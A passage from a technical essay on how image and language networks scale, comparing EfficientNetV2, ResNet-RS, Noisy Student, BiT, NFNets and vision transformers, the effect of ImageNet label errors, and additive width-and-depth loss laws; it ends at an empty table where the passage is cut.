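If EfficientNet-B6 can train 2.2 times faster, most of ResNet-RS-350's 2.7-fold speed advantage disappears, which weakens the case for ResNet-RS. However, the two measurements come from different set-ups, and a ResNet might also gain from smaller training images.

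The problem with depthwise convolutions called for a different block. The new one, called Fused-MBConv, has a single ordinary 3×3 convolution in place of the usual 1×1 expansion and depthwise convolution. For w channels and an expansion of t, this takes 9tw² multiplications per position instead of tw² + 9tw. Tan and Le replaced more and more of the blocks in B4:

| Blocks replaced in B4 | Parameters | FLOPs | Accuracy | Images per second, TPU core | Images per second, V100 GPU |
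|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 million | 4.5 billion | 82.8% | 262 | 155 |
| Stages 1 to 3 | 20.0 million | 7.5 billion | 83.1% | 362 | 216 |
| Stages 1 to 5 | 43.4 million | 21.3 billion | 83.1% | 327 | 223 |
| Stages 1 to 7 | 132.0 million | 34.4 billion | 81.7% | 254 | 206 |

Replacing the blocks in the first three stages raises FLOPs by two thirds, but the network runs almost 40% faster on both chips. The larger kernels add few parameters in the narrow early layers but a great many in the wide late ones. Replacing every block gives B4 almost seven times as many parameters and lowers its accuracy by 1.1 points, which looks like overfitting.

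Tan and Le then ran a new architecture search to find the best mixture of blocks. Here A is a design's accuracy, S its training-step time and P its number of parameters, and the score was

A · S^(−0.07) · P^(−0.05)

The search objective no longer includes FLOPs. The search covered networks about the size of B4 rather than B0, which partly answers the objection about small starting points. But it trained each of up to 1,000 candidates for only about ten epochs, and Bello and colleagues had just shown that runs of this length can favour the wrong shape. This risk was smaller here because Tan and Le reused B0's channel counts and searched only over the number of layers, kernel size, expansion ratio and block type.

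The network Tan and Le found, EfficientNetV2-S, has Fused-MBConv blocks in its first three stages and the usual MBConv blocks in the next three. It uses smaller kernels than B0 and makes up for the smaller receptive field with more layers. To enlarge it, they used compound scaling but capped test images at 480 pixels and added the extra layers mainly to the later stages. They call the second change a heuristic and give no new scaling constants.

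Bello and colleagues also scaled the stages unequally, but they added very few blocks to the last one. The type of block may explain why this differs from EfficientNetV2. A block in the last stage of a standard ResNet has about 4.5 million parameters, while one in the last stage of EfficientNetV2-S has about 1 million, so adding late layers to EfficientNetV2-S carries a much smaller risk of overfitting.

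### Raising regularisation with image size

Tan and Le also changed image size during training. Earlier researchers had saved time by starting with small images and enlarging them later, but this usually lowered accuracy. Tan and Le suspected that the fixed amount of regularisation was to blame, and trained one network at three image sizes and three strengths of RandAugment:

| RandAugment strength | 128 pixels | 192 pixels | 300 pixels |
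|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.3% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 78.0% | 81.6% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 77.7% | 81.5% | 83.2% |

Each figure is the average of three runs, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.16 points. Accuracy was highest with weak augmentation for the smallest images and with strong augmentation for the largest. Tan and Le conclude that larger images give a network more capacity and make it more prone to overfitting, even though the number of parameters stays the same.

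This complicates one of the clearest results from 2019, the two-point gap between B0 at double resolution and the compound network. Extra parameters could not explain that gap, but the high-resolution network may have needed more regularisation. In the table above, the weakest setting lowers accuracy by 0.7 points at 300 pixels, so poor regularisation might explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

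Their method, progressive learning, raises image size and regularisation together. Training has M stages, numbered from 0 to M − 1. In stage i, the image side is

S_i = S_0 + (S_e − S_0) · i / (M − 1)

where S_0 is the starting size and S_e the final one. The strength of each form of regularisation follows the same formula. With four stages of about 87 epochs each, EfficientNetV2-M trains as follows:

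| Stage | Image side | RandAugment strength | Dropout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 212 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 296 | 15 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 380 | 20 | 0.4 |

Accuracy was 84.3% when Tan and Le enlarged the images but kept the regularisation fixed, and 85.1% when they increased both together. The method also helped older networks. It more than halved the training time of a ResNet-152 with 380-pixel images and raised its accuracy from 82.4% to 82.9%.

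B7's accuracy also rose, from 84.7% to 85.0%, and its training time on 32 TPU cores fell from 139 hours to 54. EfficientNetV2-M reached 85.1% in 13 hours. The paper's reported 11-fold speedup is therefore the product of a gain of about 2.6-fold from the training method and 4.1-fold from the new network.

In the EfficientNetV2 family, accuracy gains still shrank as the models grew. EfficientNetV2-S, M and L use 8.8, 24 and 53 billion FLOPs and reach 83.9%, 85.1% and 85.7% accuracy. Tan and Le report that once accuracy passes 85%, severe overfitting makes it very difficult to improve further by enlarging the network alone.

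### Which cost to minimise

In reply to work such as ResNet-RS, Tan and Le argue that faster networks are often worse than EfficientNets in parameters and FLOPs. The best networks on each side compare like this:

| Network | Accuracy | Parameters | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-RS-350 | 84.0% | 164 million | 35 billion |
| ResNet-RS-420 | 84.4% | 192 million | 64 billion |
| EfficientNet-B6, smaller training images | 84.6% | 43 million | 19 billion |
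| EfficientNetV2-S | 83.9% | 22 million | 8.8 billion |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 85.1% | 54 million | 24 billion |

EfficientNet-B6 is slightly more accurate than ResNet-RS-420, with less than a quarter of the parameters and less than a third of the FLOPs. Both groups' figures are sound, but they measure efficiency differently. Bello and colleagues minimise training time for a given accuracy, and argue that time and memory usually matter more than FLOPs or parameters. Tan and Le minimised FLOPs in 2019, and both training time and parameters in 2021.

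A scaling rule that works best when judged by parameter count can work poorly when judged by training time. Larger images add no parameters but slow training. Extra layers in the middle of a ResNet run quickly, even though they add many parameters by EfficientNet's standards.

EfficientNetV2 suggests that the trade-off between speed and size is partly avoidable. In Tan and Le's tests on a V100 GPU, EfficientNetV2-S classified 901 images per second, compared with 291 for EfficientNet-B5, which is about equally accurate but has more parameters. Most of that improvement must come from the blocks and the layout, because changing the proportions of an existing network had never improved both speed and size so much.

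### The original rule in particle physics

Designers still use the 2019 constants, sometimes at sizes far from those for which Tan and Le chose them. In *CNN on 'Top'*, Baruah, Mondal and colleagues (2025) applied them to jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce at the Large Hadron Collider. The task is to distinguish jets produced by top quarks from those produced by lighter quarks and gluons. The dataset has two million simulated jets, half of them from top quarks, and each becomes a small image whose three channels record momentum, mass and energy.

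To fit EfficientNet to such images, Baruah and colleagues kept α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15 but made φ negative. An input of 40 pixels requires φ ≈ −12.3, since 224 × 1.15^(−12.3) ≈ 40, and an input of 64 pixels requires φ ≈ −9. At φ = −9 the depth factor is about 0.19, which would leave less than one block even in B0's longest stage, so rounding up gives every stage exactly one block. Below about φ = −7.6, depth can't shrink further, and the compound rule changes only width and resolution.

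The networks did well for their size. In an earlier version of the paper, a network with 162,000 parameters classified 92.59% of jets correctly from images alone. LeNet, a simple convolutional network from the 1990s, reached at most 92.56% with 1.25 million parameters. Adding measured properties of the whole jet, such as its total momentum, raised the smaller network's accuracy to 93.12%. In the latest version, a scaled-up network with 515,000 parameters reaches 93.49%, close to the 93.60% of ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network with 1.46 million.

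These results are better evidence about EfficientNet's blocks than about its proportions, because Baruah and colleagues did not shrink the network in any other way for comparison. Raising the input size from 40 to 64 pixels added only 0.11 points with images alone and 0.01 with the extra measurements. But both networks received the same 28×28 jet images, enlarged to fit, so the higher resolution contained no new detail. Han and colleagues had found that the reversed rule gets worse the further it shrinks B0, and these networks are shrunk much further. Baruah and colleagues call for a systematic search for scalable networks designed for jets.

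## 2019 to 2026: what more training data does to the plateau

If large networks stopped improving because ImageNet has only 1.28 million training images, the same architectures should get past their old plateau when trained on more images. Large networks should also gain at least as much as small ones, though theories differ on how much more. The joint error formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues adds a data term to a model term, so it predicts roughly equal gains in percentage points at every size. If error instead depends only on whichever is more limiting, data or model size, extra images should barely help a small network but help a large one a lot.

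### Noisy Student: letting a network label the images

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, trained EfficientNets on more images without paying anyone to label them. They first trained a "teacher" network on ImageNet, then used it to estimate the probability of each ImageNet class for photographs from JFT, a private Google dataset of about 300 million images. (They ignored JFT's own labels.) With these estimates as "pseudo-labels", they trained a "student" network, at least as large as the teacher, on the ImageNet and JFT images together. The student can then be used as the teacher in another round.

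"Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification" kept only the JFT images that EfficientNet-B0 classified with confidence above 0.3, up to 130,000 per class, and duplicated images in classes that had fewer. This left 81 million different images, over 60 times as many as in ImageNet.

A student identical to its teacher would already match the pseudo-labels and learn nothing from them. Xie and colleagues therefore made the student's task harder by adding noise through RandAugment, dropout and stochastic depth, all of which they turned off when the teacher labelled the images. With a B5 teacher and a B5 student, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.1%, but it reached only 84.3% without the noise on the pseudo-labelled images.

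Here are the results for the whole family, with the gain over training on ImageNet alone in brackets:

| Network | ImageNet only | Teacher of the same size | EfficientNet-L2 as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3% | 78.1% (+0.8) | 78.8% (+1.5) |
| B1 | 79.2% | 80.2% (+1.0) | 81.5% (+2.3) |
| B2 | 80.0% | 81.1% (+1.1) | 82.4% (+2.4) |
| B3 | 81.7% | 82.5% (+0.8) | 84.1% (+2.4) |
| B4 | 83.2% | 84.4% (+1.2) | 85.3% (+2.1) |
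| B5 | 84.0% | 85.1% (+1.1) | 86.1% (+2.1) |
| B6 | 84.5% | 85.9% (+1.4) | 86.4% (+1.9) |
| B7 | 85.0% | 86.4% (+1.4) | 86.9% (+1.9) |

Tan and Le's 2019 paper lists B5 at 83.6%, so B5 improved by 2.5 points in total. A better training recipe added 0.4 of those points before Xie and colleagues added any images.

When each student learned from a teacher of its own size, the larger students gained slightly more. However, they also had better teachers, and B0 trained on fewer pseudo-labelled images per step than the others. When every student learned from L2, B2 and B3 gained the most.

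L2 is an EfficientNet with 480 million parameters, compared with B7's 66 million. Trained on ImageNet alone, it reached 85.5%, only 0.5 points above B7. With pseudo-labelled images added, it reached 87.6% in the first round, 88.1% in the second and 88.4% in the third. For the third round, Xie and colleagues raised the ratio of pseudo-labelled to labelled images from 14:1 to 28:1. The best B7 reached 86.9%, so the extra images tripled L2's lead to 1.5 points. This is the paper's best evidence that very large networks had too few training images. The smaller B4, by contrast, reached 83.9% with a sixteenth of the pseudo-labelled set and 84.0% with all of it.

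The weakness of this evidence is that the labels come from another strong network. A student can improve by imitating a better teacher, even if it already had enough images. About half of B5's gain appeared only when L2 replaced B5 as the teacher, although the pool of images stayed the same. This is less of a problem for L2, because its first teacher was a B7 trained only on ImageNet, and L2 became much more accurate than that B7.

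### BiT: five ResNets and three labelled datasets

Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, avoided the teacher problem by using images that already had labels. They first trained, or pretrained, five ResNets, from 50 layers at standard width to 152 layers at four times the standard width. They used three datasets: the usual 1.28 million ImageNet images, the full ImageNet collection of 14.2 million images in about 21,000 classes (ImageNet-21k), and JFT's 300 million images. An automatic system had labelled JFT, and about 20% of its labels are noisy. They then fine-tuned the networks, training them a little further on the task of interest, such as the usual 1,000-class ImageNet.

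Larger networks helped less when pretrained on the smallest dataset than on the two larger ones. The smallest network, a ResNet-50, could do worse when pretrained on the larger JFT dataset than on ImageNet-21k, so anyone who had tested only that network might have concluded that more images don't help.

The largest network, with 928 million parameters, improved at both steps:

| Pretraining images | Top-1 accuracy | Error |
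|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 81.30% | 18.70% |
| 14.2 million | 85.39% | 14.61% |
| 300 million | 87.54% | 12.46% |

Each doubling of the data multiplied the error by about 0.93 in the first step and 0.96 in the second. Hestness and colleagues had found a factor of about 0.81 when they trained on more of ImageNet. An image with a noisier label, or from a class that the test doesn't include, probably reduces the error less than another ImageNet image would, so this comparison can't show how close the network was to a limit.

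Computation grew along with the data. When Kolesnikov and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet-21k but processed only as many images in total as in a standard ImageNet run, accuracy fell. They had to train several times longer before the larger dataset helped. On JFT, one network seemed to have stopped improving after eight GPU-weeks but had clearly improved after eight GPU-months, so some apparent plateaus are training runs that ended too early.

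The first row of the table is also a weak baseline, since B7 reached 84.3% on the same 1.28 million images with a fourteenth of the parameters. BiT's pretraining used little regularisation, so part of the 4.1-point gain from ImageNet-21k probably came from reducing overfitting that a better training recipe would have reduced without the extra data.

### EfficientNetV2 on ImageNet-21k

Tan and Le pretrained EfficientNetV2, which already had strong regularisation, on 13 million images from the same collection:

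| Network | Parameters | ImageNet only | With ImageNet-21k | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | 22 million | 83.9% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 54 million | 85.1% | 86.2% | 1.1 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 120 million | 85.7% | 86.8% | 1.1 |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | 208 million | not reported | 87.3% | |

The gains are about a quarter of BiT's and barely vary with model size. This fits the additive formula better than a strict bottleneck, although the three networks with both results cover only a fivefold range of parameter counts. XL would be the most informative case, but it has no ImageNet-only result.

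Adding data still took less training time than enlarging the network, and it improved accuracy more. EfficientNetV2-M with ImageNet-21k reached 86.2% accuracy after 15 hours of training on 32 TPU cores, while the larger EfficientNetV2-L without the extra data reached 85.7% after 24 hours.

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt, outperforms EfficientNetV2 after pretraining on the same collection, which it calls ImageNet-22K.

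### NFNets on four billion images

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, pretrained NFNets, a family of large convolutional networks, on JFT-4B, which has about 4 billion labelled images in 30,000 classes. Depth doubles from the F0 version to F1, from F1 to F3 and from F3 to F7, and two further versions are also wider. The training images stayed at 224 pixels. Each network trained for between a quarter of an epoch and eight epochs.

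Smith and colleagues plotted the loss on 130,000 held-out JFT images against computation, from 400 to 110,000 TPU core-hours. On logarithmic axes, the best results lay close to a straight line, without the break that Bello and colleagues had seen among large ResNets on ImageNet. To stay on the line, network size and the number of epochs had to increase at about the same rate.

Most of this growth went into depth and none into resolution. A more balanced family might have had a lower loss at every budget. But uneven growth evidently doesn't have to bend the curve within this range when images are plentiful, which makes the small dataset a more likely cause of the break on ImageNet.

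After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the largest NFNet reached 90.3% accuracy, or 90.4% with several augmented copies of each image per batch. The best NFNet trained on ImageNet alone had reached 86.8%. The error fell from 13.2% to 9.6%, though the two networks differ in size as well as in data.

### A saturating law for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, in place of convolutions, uses an operation called attention, which lets every patch draw on information from all the others. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reported that, after pretraining on JFT, these networks matched the accuracy of ResNets with two to four times less computation. Smith and colleagues object that such comparisons used weak convolutional baselines. Their best NFNet almost matched the 90.45% accuracy of the best transformer in *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and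 colleagues, 2021), and they estimate that it needed well under half the pretraining time on the same chips. The two kinds of network may therefore respond to data in similar ways, and the transformer experiments are more detailed.

Zhai and colleagues trained transformers of 5 million to almost 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images. They described the best ImageNet error E for a given amount of computation C by

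E = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c

The curve is close to a pure power law over more than two orders of magnitude of computation. The constant d corrects it at the low end, because even a network with almost no training does no worse than guessing. The constant c is the level at which the curve flattens, even when data and model size grow along with computation. The largest networks had begun to improve less than the power law predicts.

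They also varied the network and the dataset separately. To measure quality, they froze each pretrained network and fitted a simple classifier to its outputs, using ten ImageNet images per class. These are the lowest errors for each combination at any training length:

| Network | Parameters | 30 million images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ti/16 | 5.5 million | 48.4% | 48.1% | 47.8% | 47.9% |
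| S/16 | 22 million | 33.5% | 32.5% | 32.6% | 32.4% |
| B/16 | 86 million | 28.6% | 23.7% | 23.3% | 23.2% |
| L/16 | 303 million | 27.8% | 20.5% | 19.0% | 18.5% |

Increasing the training data a hundredfold, from 30 million images to 3 billion, lowers the error of the smallest network by 0.5 points and that of the largest by 9.3. Going from B/16 to L/16 lowers the error by 0.8 points with 30 million images and by 4.7 with 3 billion. With more data, gains clearly level off at a larger model size, and the pattern looks much more like a data bottleneck than like the equal gains of EfficientNetV2.

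L/16 also overfitted the smallest dataset. Its error was lowest after 400,000 training steps and had risen to 32.8% by 4 million steps.

These datasets differ in more than size. When Zhai and colleagues switched from 300 million to 3 billion images with the same network, fine-tuned accuracy rose by about a point for both small and large networks. In the ten-image test, the advantage appeared before training had gone through the smaller set once, so overfitting can't be the only reason. The images in the larger dataset were probably better on average.

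The plateau c need not contradict the straight line for NFNets, because the two groups measured different things. Smith and colleagues fitted the loss on JFT, their pretraining dataset, whereas Zhai and colleagues fitted the error on ImageNet. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) compared performance on the pretraining dataset with performance on other tasks for more than 1,400 transformers and 233 ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21k. As pretraining accuracy rose, accuracy on eight other tasks levelled off, and the fitted curves suggest that it could stay below 100% even if pretraining accuracy were perfect. A model's loss on JFT can therefore keep improving steadily while its error on ImageNet levels off.

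### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Some ImageNet error would remain however large the network or the dataset, because some images have wrong or arbitrary labels. ImageNet's creators searched the web for images of each class and asked annotators whether that class was present, without having them compare it with the alternatives. Each image got only one label, though a photograph of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard has several right answers. ImageNet also treats "sunglass" and "sunglasses" as separate classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes groups of duplicate images in which every copy has a different label.

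Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation images. Six networks proposed candidate labels, and where they did not all agree with the original one, five people judged each candidate. This affected about half of the 50,000 images. Beyer and colleagues dropped 3,163 images for which no label survived and counted a prediction as right if it matched any accepted label. They call the new labels ReaL:

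| Network | Error, original labels | Error, ReaL labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.90% | 17.06% | 6.84 |
| ResNet-152 with later refinements | 15.81% | 11.35% | 4.46 |
| BiT, 14 million images | 14.60% | 10.98% | 3.62 |
| BiT, 300 million images | 12.45% | 9.46% | 2.99 |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | 11.62% | 9.45% | 2.17 |

The original labels have an error of 9.98% by this standard, so the last two networks match the new labels more often than the original labels do.

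The difference gets smaller further down the table, partly because strong networks learn the original annotators' habits. For example, most images labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard. Choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original one 30% of the time, but L2 matched it 71% of the time. L2's 0.8-point lead over the best BiT network disappears on the new labels.

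In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation set again, using a small team of trained annotators who could consult the predictions of several models. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label, and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. Yet the best NFNet has an error of only 9.6% on the original labels. That would be nearly impossible if the wrong labels were random, so networks must be reproducing many of the annotators' mistakes.

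This also explains why the new labels raise the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2 points. Multimodal language models, which probably have less exposure to the patterns in ImageNet's labels, gain 5 to 6 points.

Wrong labels do harm during training as well. Beyer and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels disagreed with the predictions of a BiT network, then trained ResNets on the rest. After 270 epochs, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 77.8% for ResNet-50 and from 78.3% to 79.6% for ResNet-152. After 900 epochs the gains were 1.5 and 1.9 points. Fewer images thus gave better results, and the larger network gained more. Some of the overfitting that researchers blame on too few images may really come from memorising wrong labels. (The BiT network had itself learned from JFT, so the cleaned dataset indirectly benefits from those images too.)

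### How much each explanation can account for

The curve fitted to B0 to B7 levels off at 15% error. With extra images, L2 reached 11.6% and the best NFNet 9.6%, so error could fall at least 5.4 points below that plateau. These networks were also larger and had better training recipes, so the extra images explain only part of the improvement. Comparisons within each family suggest that extra data lowered error by about 1 point for EfficientNetV2, 1.9 for B7, 2.9 for L2 and 3.6 for the NFNets. The figures for B7 and L2 include any gains from their teacher networks.

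Label problems account for between 1 and 4.5 points of error in a network about as accurate as B7. The lower figure comes from Volkov and colleagues and the higher one from the refined ResNet-152 in the ReaL table, where dropping the unlabelled images may have removed some hard cases. The true share could be larger. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that human raters clearly preferred the official label in only 19% of the best BiT network's ImageNet mistakes. But the other 81% include cases where the raters were unsure, and a network can be wrong about a dog's breed even when the raters couldn't identify it.

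Neither explanation fully accounts for the bend in the curve, which is a separate matter from its height. The following slopes on log-log axes show how quickly error falls as parameters grow. A pure power law would give the same slope in every column:

| Results | B0 to B4 | B4 to B7 | B7 to L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and Le, 2019 | 0.23 | 0.07 | |
| Xie and colleagues, ImageNet only | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
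| Xie and colleagues, with pseudo-labelled images (B0 to B7 taught by L2) | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Tan and Le, 2019, after subtracting 4.5 points for label problems | 0.30 | 0.09 | |

Subtracting 4.5 points from every error rate leaves the curve almost as bent as before. Straightening it would require subtracting about 15 points, far more than any relabelling study supports. Label problems therefore raise the error rates but explain little of why the curve flattens between B4 and B7.

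Extra images change the slope most clearly above B7, where they more than triple it. Between B4 and B7 they lower the error of all four networks but leave the slope unchanged, so a shortage of images may not be the main reason for the flattening there. Pseudo-labels are an imperfect test of this because every student learned some of the same teacher's mistakes. Training B0 to B7 on a large dataset with independent labels would be a better test.

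## 2020 to 2026: separate limits from depth and from width

EfficientNet's gains from model size still level off between B4 and B7 with extra images or cleaner labels, so the networks' proportions are another possible cause. Tan and Le's receptive-field argument doesn't include a formula for where the gains from scaling a single dimension should stop. Since 2020, researchers have proposed such formulas for transformers, mostly language models.

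A language transformer represents each piece of text (a token) as a list of numbers, and every layer updates that list, using attention to draw on other tokens. Its width w is the length of the list, and its depth d is the number of layers. It has about 12·d·w² parameters, so computation per token grows roughly in proportion to depth and to the square of width, as it does per image in a convolutional network with a fixed image size. The loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token.

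### How fast width should grow with depth

Tan and Le's rule sets d = 1.2^φ and w = 1.1^φ. The first equation gives φ = ln d / ln 1.2, and putting this into the second gives

w = 1.1^(ln d / ln 1.2) = d^(ln 1.1 / ln 1.2) ≈ d^0.52

Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the width by 1.44. The released B7 comes close to this, with twice B0's width and 3.44 times as many blocks, so its width scales as depth to the power 0.56.

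If depth and width took equal shares of the extra FLOPs, width would grow as depth to the power of exactly 0.5 (d = w²). In the width-heavy rule of Dollár and colleagues, width grows as s^0.4 and depth as s^0.1 when FLOPs grow by a factor s, so the power is 4. Networks scaled by this rule were nearly as accurate as EfficientNets up to 4 billion FLOPs, so accuracy must depend only weakly on the power over that range.

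Kaplan and colleagues had also noticed that EfficientNet's rule makes width a power of depth. For language models they put the exponent at roughly one, which keeps the ratio of width to depth constant. They considered the shape much less important than the total size. At a fixed number of parameters, changing the ratio of width to depth 40-fold had only a slight effect on the loss. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

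However, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 1.5 times as many parameters, because in their power law the loss is proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.076. Their conclusion also depends on leaving the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, out of the parameter count. When they included it, the loss seemed to depend strongly on the number of layers as well as the number of parameters.

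### A depth threshold that rises with width

In *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020), Levine, Wies and colleagues objected that Kaplan and colleagues had based their conclusion on a curve that lumped together all networks with more than six layers. Levine's group expected depth to help only up to a threshold that rises with width.

Their theory covers a simplified transformer without normalisation or ReLUs. Each attention layer multiplies together three copies of its input, so the number of inputs the network can combine roughly triples with each layer. To measure how closely the network links its inputs, they split the inputs into two halves and wrote the output as a sum of products, in which one factor depends only on the first half and the other only on the second. The separation rank is the smallest number of products needed. If it is 1, the network does not model any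 relation between the halves.

Below a depth of log₃ w, the logarithm of this rank grows roughly as 3^d, so a shallower network would need to be enormously wider to match a deeper one. Above that depth, the logarithm grows only as d·w, and adding layers has no clear advantage over adding width. A network with a width of 729 would reach the threshold at six layers, since 3⁶ = 729.

A high separation rank doesn't guarantee a low loss, so Levine and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers and 1 million to 600 million parameters. Among networks of equal size, the deeper ones did better only when they were wide enough. At small sizes they did worse than the shallow ones, which the theory had not predicted. The width at which it pays to move to a deeper network followed

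w ≈ e^(5.04 + 0.0555·d)

The threshold width grew exponentially with depth in the experiments, as it does in the theory, but much more slowly. It grew by 5.7% with each layer, whereas in the theory it triples.

Under this law, width should grow faster relative to depth as a network gets deeper. If a network of d layers is made 1% deeper, its width should grow by 0.0555·d percent, which is about 0.5% at nine layers, 1% at 18 and 4.4% at 80. Tan and Le's rule instead makes width grow as a fixed power of depth, so it could suit a small network and leave a large one too narrow. If convolutional networks behave in the same way, this would support Bello and colleagues' objection to extrapolating from small networks.

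Levine and colleagues applied the curve to GPT-3, a family of language models with up to 175 billion parameters. The largest has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, while the optimum on the curve is 80 layers and a width of 13,500. The 13-billion version seems too shallow, with 40 layers instead of 60. For a trillion parameters, they recommend 95 layers and a width of about 30,000. This extrapolates to more than a thousand times the size of the largest network they trained, and their stated uncertainty of about 20% is valid only if the exponential law still holds there.

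### One term for width and one for depth

Later researchers proposed a simpler form, in which width and depth each contribute their own part of the loss:

loss = E + A/w^β + B/d^α

A, B, α and β are positive constants, and α and β are unrelated to the α and β in Tan and Le's rule. E is the loss that remains however deep or wide the network is, including the part caused by too little training data.

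If width grows while depth stays fixed, A/w^β approaches zero and the loss levels off at E + B/d^α. If only depth grows, the loss levels off at E + A/w^β. Scaling one dimension therefore gives a saturating power law whose plateau depends on the dimension held fixed. Growing both shrinks both terms, so the loss can approach E. The form also fits the width sweeps that Tan and Le ran on B0 and on a deeper version of it with larger images, since a deeper network levels off at a lower loss.

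### Why the width term should fall as 1/w

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, explained the width term by the crowding of many features into few dimensions. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in lists of at most a few thousand numbers. A space with w dimensions has room for only w perpendicular directions, so if the model gives each of these features its own direction, the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition.

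For ν vectors of length 1 in w dimensions, the largest overlap (the dot product of two different vectors) must be at least

√[(ν − w) / (w·(ν − 1))]

When ν is much larger than w, the overlap is close to 1/√w. The overlap determines how strongly one feature leaks into another, and a squared-error loss squares it, so this part of the loss scales as 1/w. Doubling the width would halve it.

They tested the idea on a small network that compressed up to 10,240 features into far fewer dimensions and then reconstructed them. When the network represented all the features, the loss fell as 1/w for a wide range of feature frequencies. When it represented only the most common features, the exponent depended on how quickly the frequencies fell off. Changing the weight decay switched the network between these two behaviours.

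In four families of real language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap also fell roughly as 1/w. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell with width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The wider models in these families are usually deeper too, which weakens this as evidence for a separate width term. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest treating the loss as the sum of a width function and a depth function, but only as a conceptual discussion, and they leave the depth function unknown.

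The 1/w law of Bahri and colleagues has a different origin from crowding, which occurs when there are far more features than dimensions. The law describes very wide networks with a fixed training set.

### Why the depth term should fall as 1/d

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, supplied the missing function. They considered three ways extra layers might help. Each new layer could handle a higher level of abstraction, the layers could follow a smooth path in smaller steps, or many similar layers could make the same kind of correction and average out their errors.

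To find out which explanation is closest to the truth, they measured the angle by which each layer turns a token's list of numbers. In Pythia-410m, a language model with 24 layers, the first and last layers turned it by large angles, while the middle layers turned it by small and nearly equal angles for 99.6% of tokens. The angles were smaller in deeper models, roughly in proportion to 1/d, but the early layers should have kept doing the same work if extra layers added new levels of abstraction. Successive changes were also only weakly correlated, which doesn't look like a smooth path, so averaging is the remaining explanation.

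The exponent then follows from elementary statistics. Suppose each of d layers supplies 1/d of the required change, with its own random error. The error per layer is proportional to 1/d. If the errors are independent, their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

√d · (1/d) = 1/√d

Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so it is proportional to 1/d. If the layers took small steps along a smooth path, the error per layer would be proportional to 1/d², and the same calculation would give a loss proportional to 1/d³.

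They checked both predictions by training networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer "teacher". When the teacher's layers were all different and random, the exponent was close to 1. When its layers were identical, which makes the path smooth, the exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3 at the end.

For real language models, Liu and colleagues fitted the additive form, plus a term for the amount of training text, to 203 results from the Chinchilla models. Hoffmann and colleagues trained these models in 2022 to study how loss depends on model size and data. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. The formula's predictions differed from the measured losses by 0.4% on average, and were equally accurate on results held out from the fit.

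The good fit doesn't prove that the two terms are separate. The deeper Chinchilla models are mostly wider as well, with depth growing about as width to the power 0.67, so a different formula might fit equally well. The precision of the depth exponent is also unclear, because repeating the fit on random resamples of the data gave a spread of only 0.02, a fifteenth of the stated error. Leaving out the first and last layers, which behave differently, lowers the exponent slightly, from 1.2 to 1.1.

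The averaging explanation is close to the ensemble view of ResNets that Veit and colleagues proposed in 2016, but it also gives a rate at which error falls with depth. If averaging is the cause, doubling the depth from 100 to 200 layers would halve the depth term of the error.

### A worked example

Let A, B, α and β all equal 1, and start from w = d = 1. The loss above E is then 1/w + 1/d = 2, and the compute is d·w² = 1. Suppose compute grows 64-fold. Increasing only depth gives d = 64 and a loss above E of 1 + 1/64 ≈ 1.02. Increasing only width gives w = 8 and a loss above E of 1 + 1/8 ≈ 1.13. In both cases, almost all the remaining loss above E comes from the dimension that didn't grow. Increasing both to d = w = 4 uses the same compute and reduces the loss above E to 0.50.

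To find the best split, note that raising d by 1% and lowering w by half a percent leaves d·w² unchanged. The depth term then falls by α percent of its value, and the width term rises by β/2 percent of its value. At the optimum these changes cancel:

α · B/d^α = (β/2) · A/w^β

With all the constants equal to 1, this becomes 1/d = 1/(2w), or d = 2w. Putting that into d·w² = 64 gives 2w³ = 64, so w ≈ 3.17 and d ≈ 6.35. The loss above E is 0.315 + 0.157 ≈ 0.47. A second 64-fold increase makes the differences clearer:

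| How the network grows | Depth and width at 64 times the cost | Loss above E | Loss above E at 4,096 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
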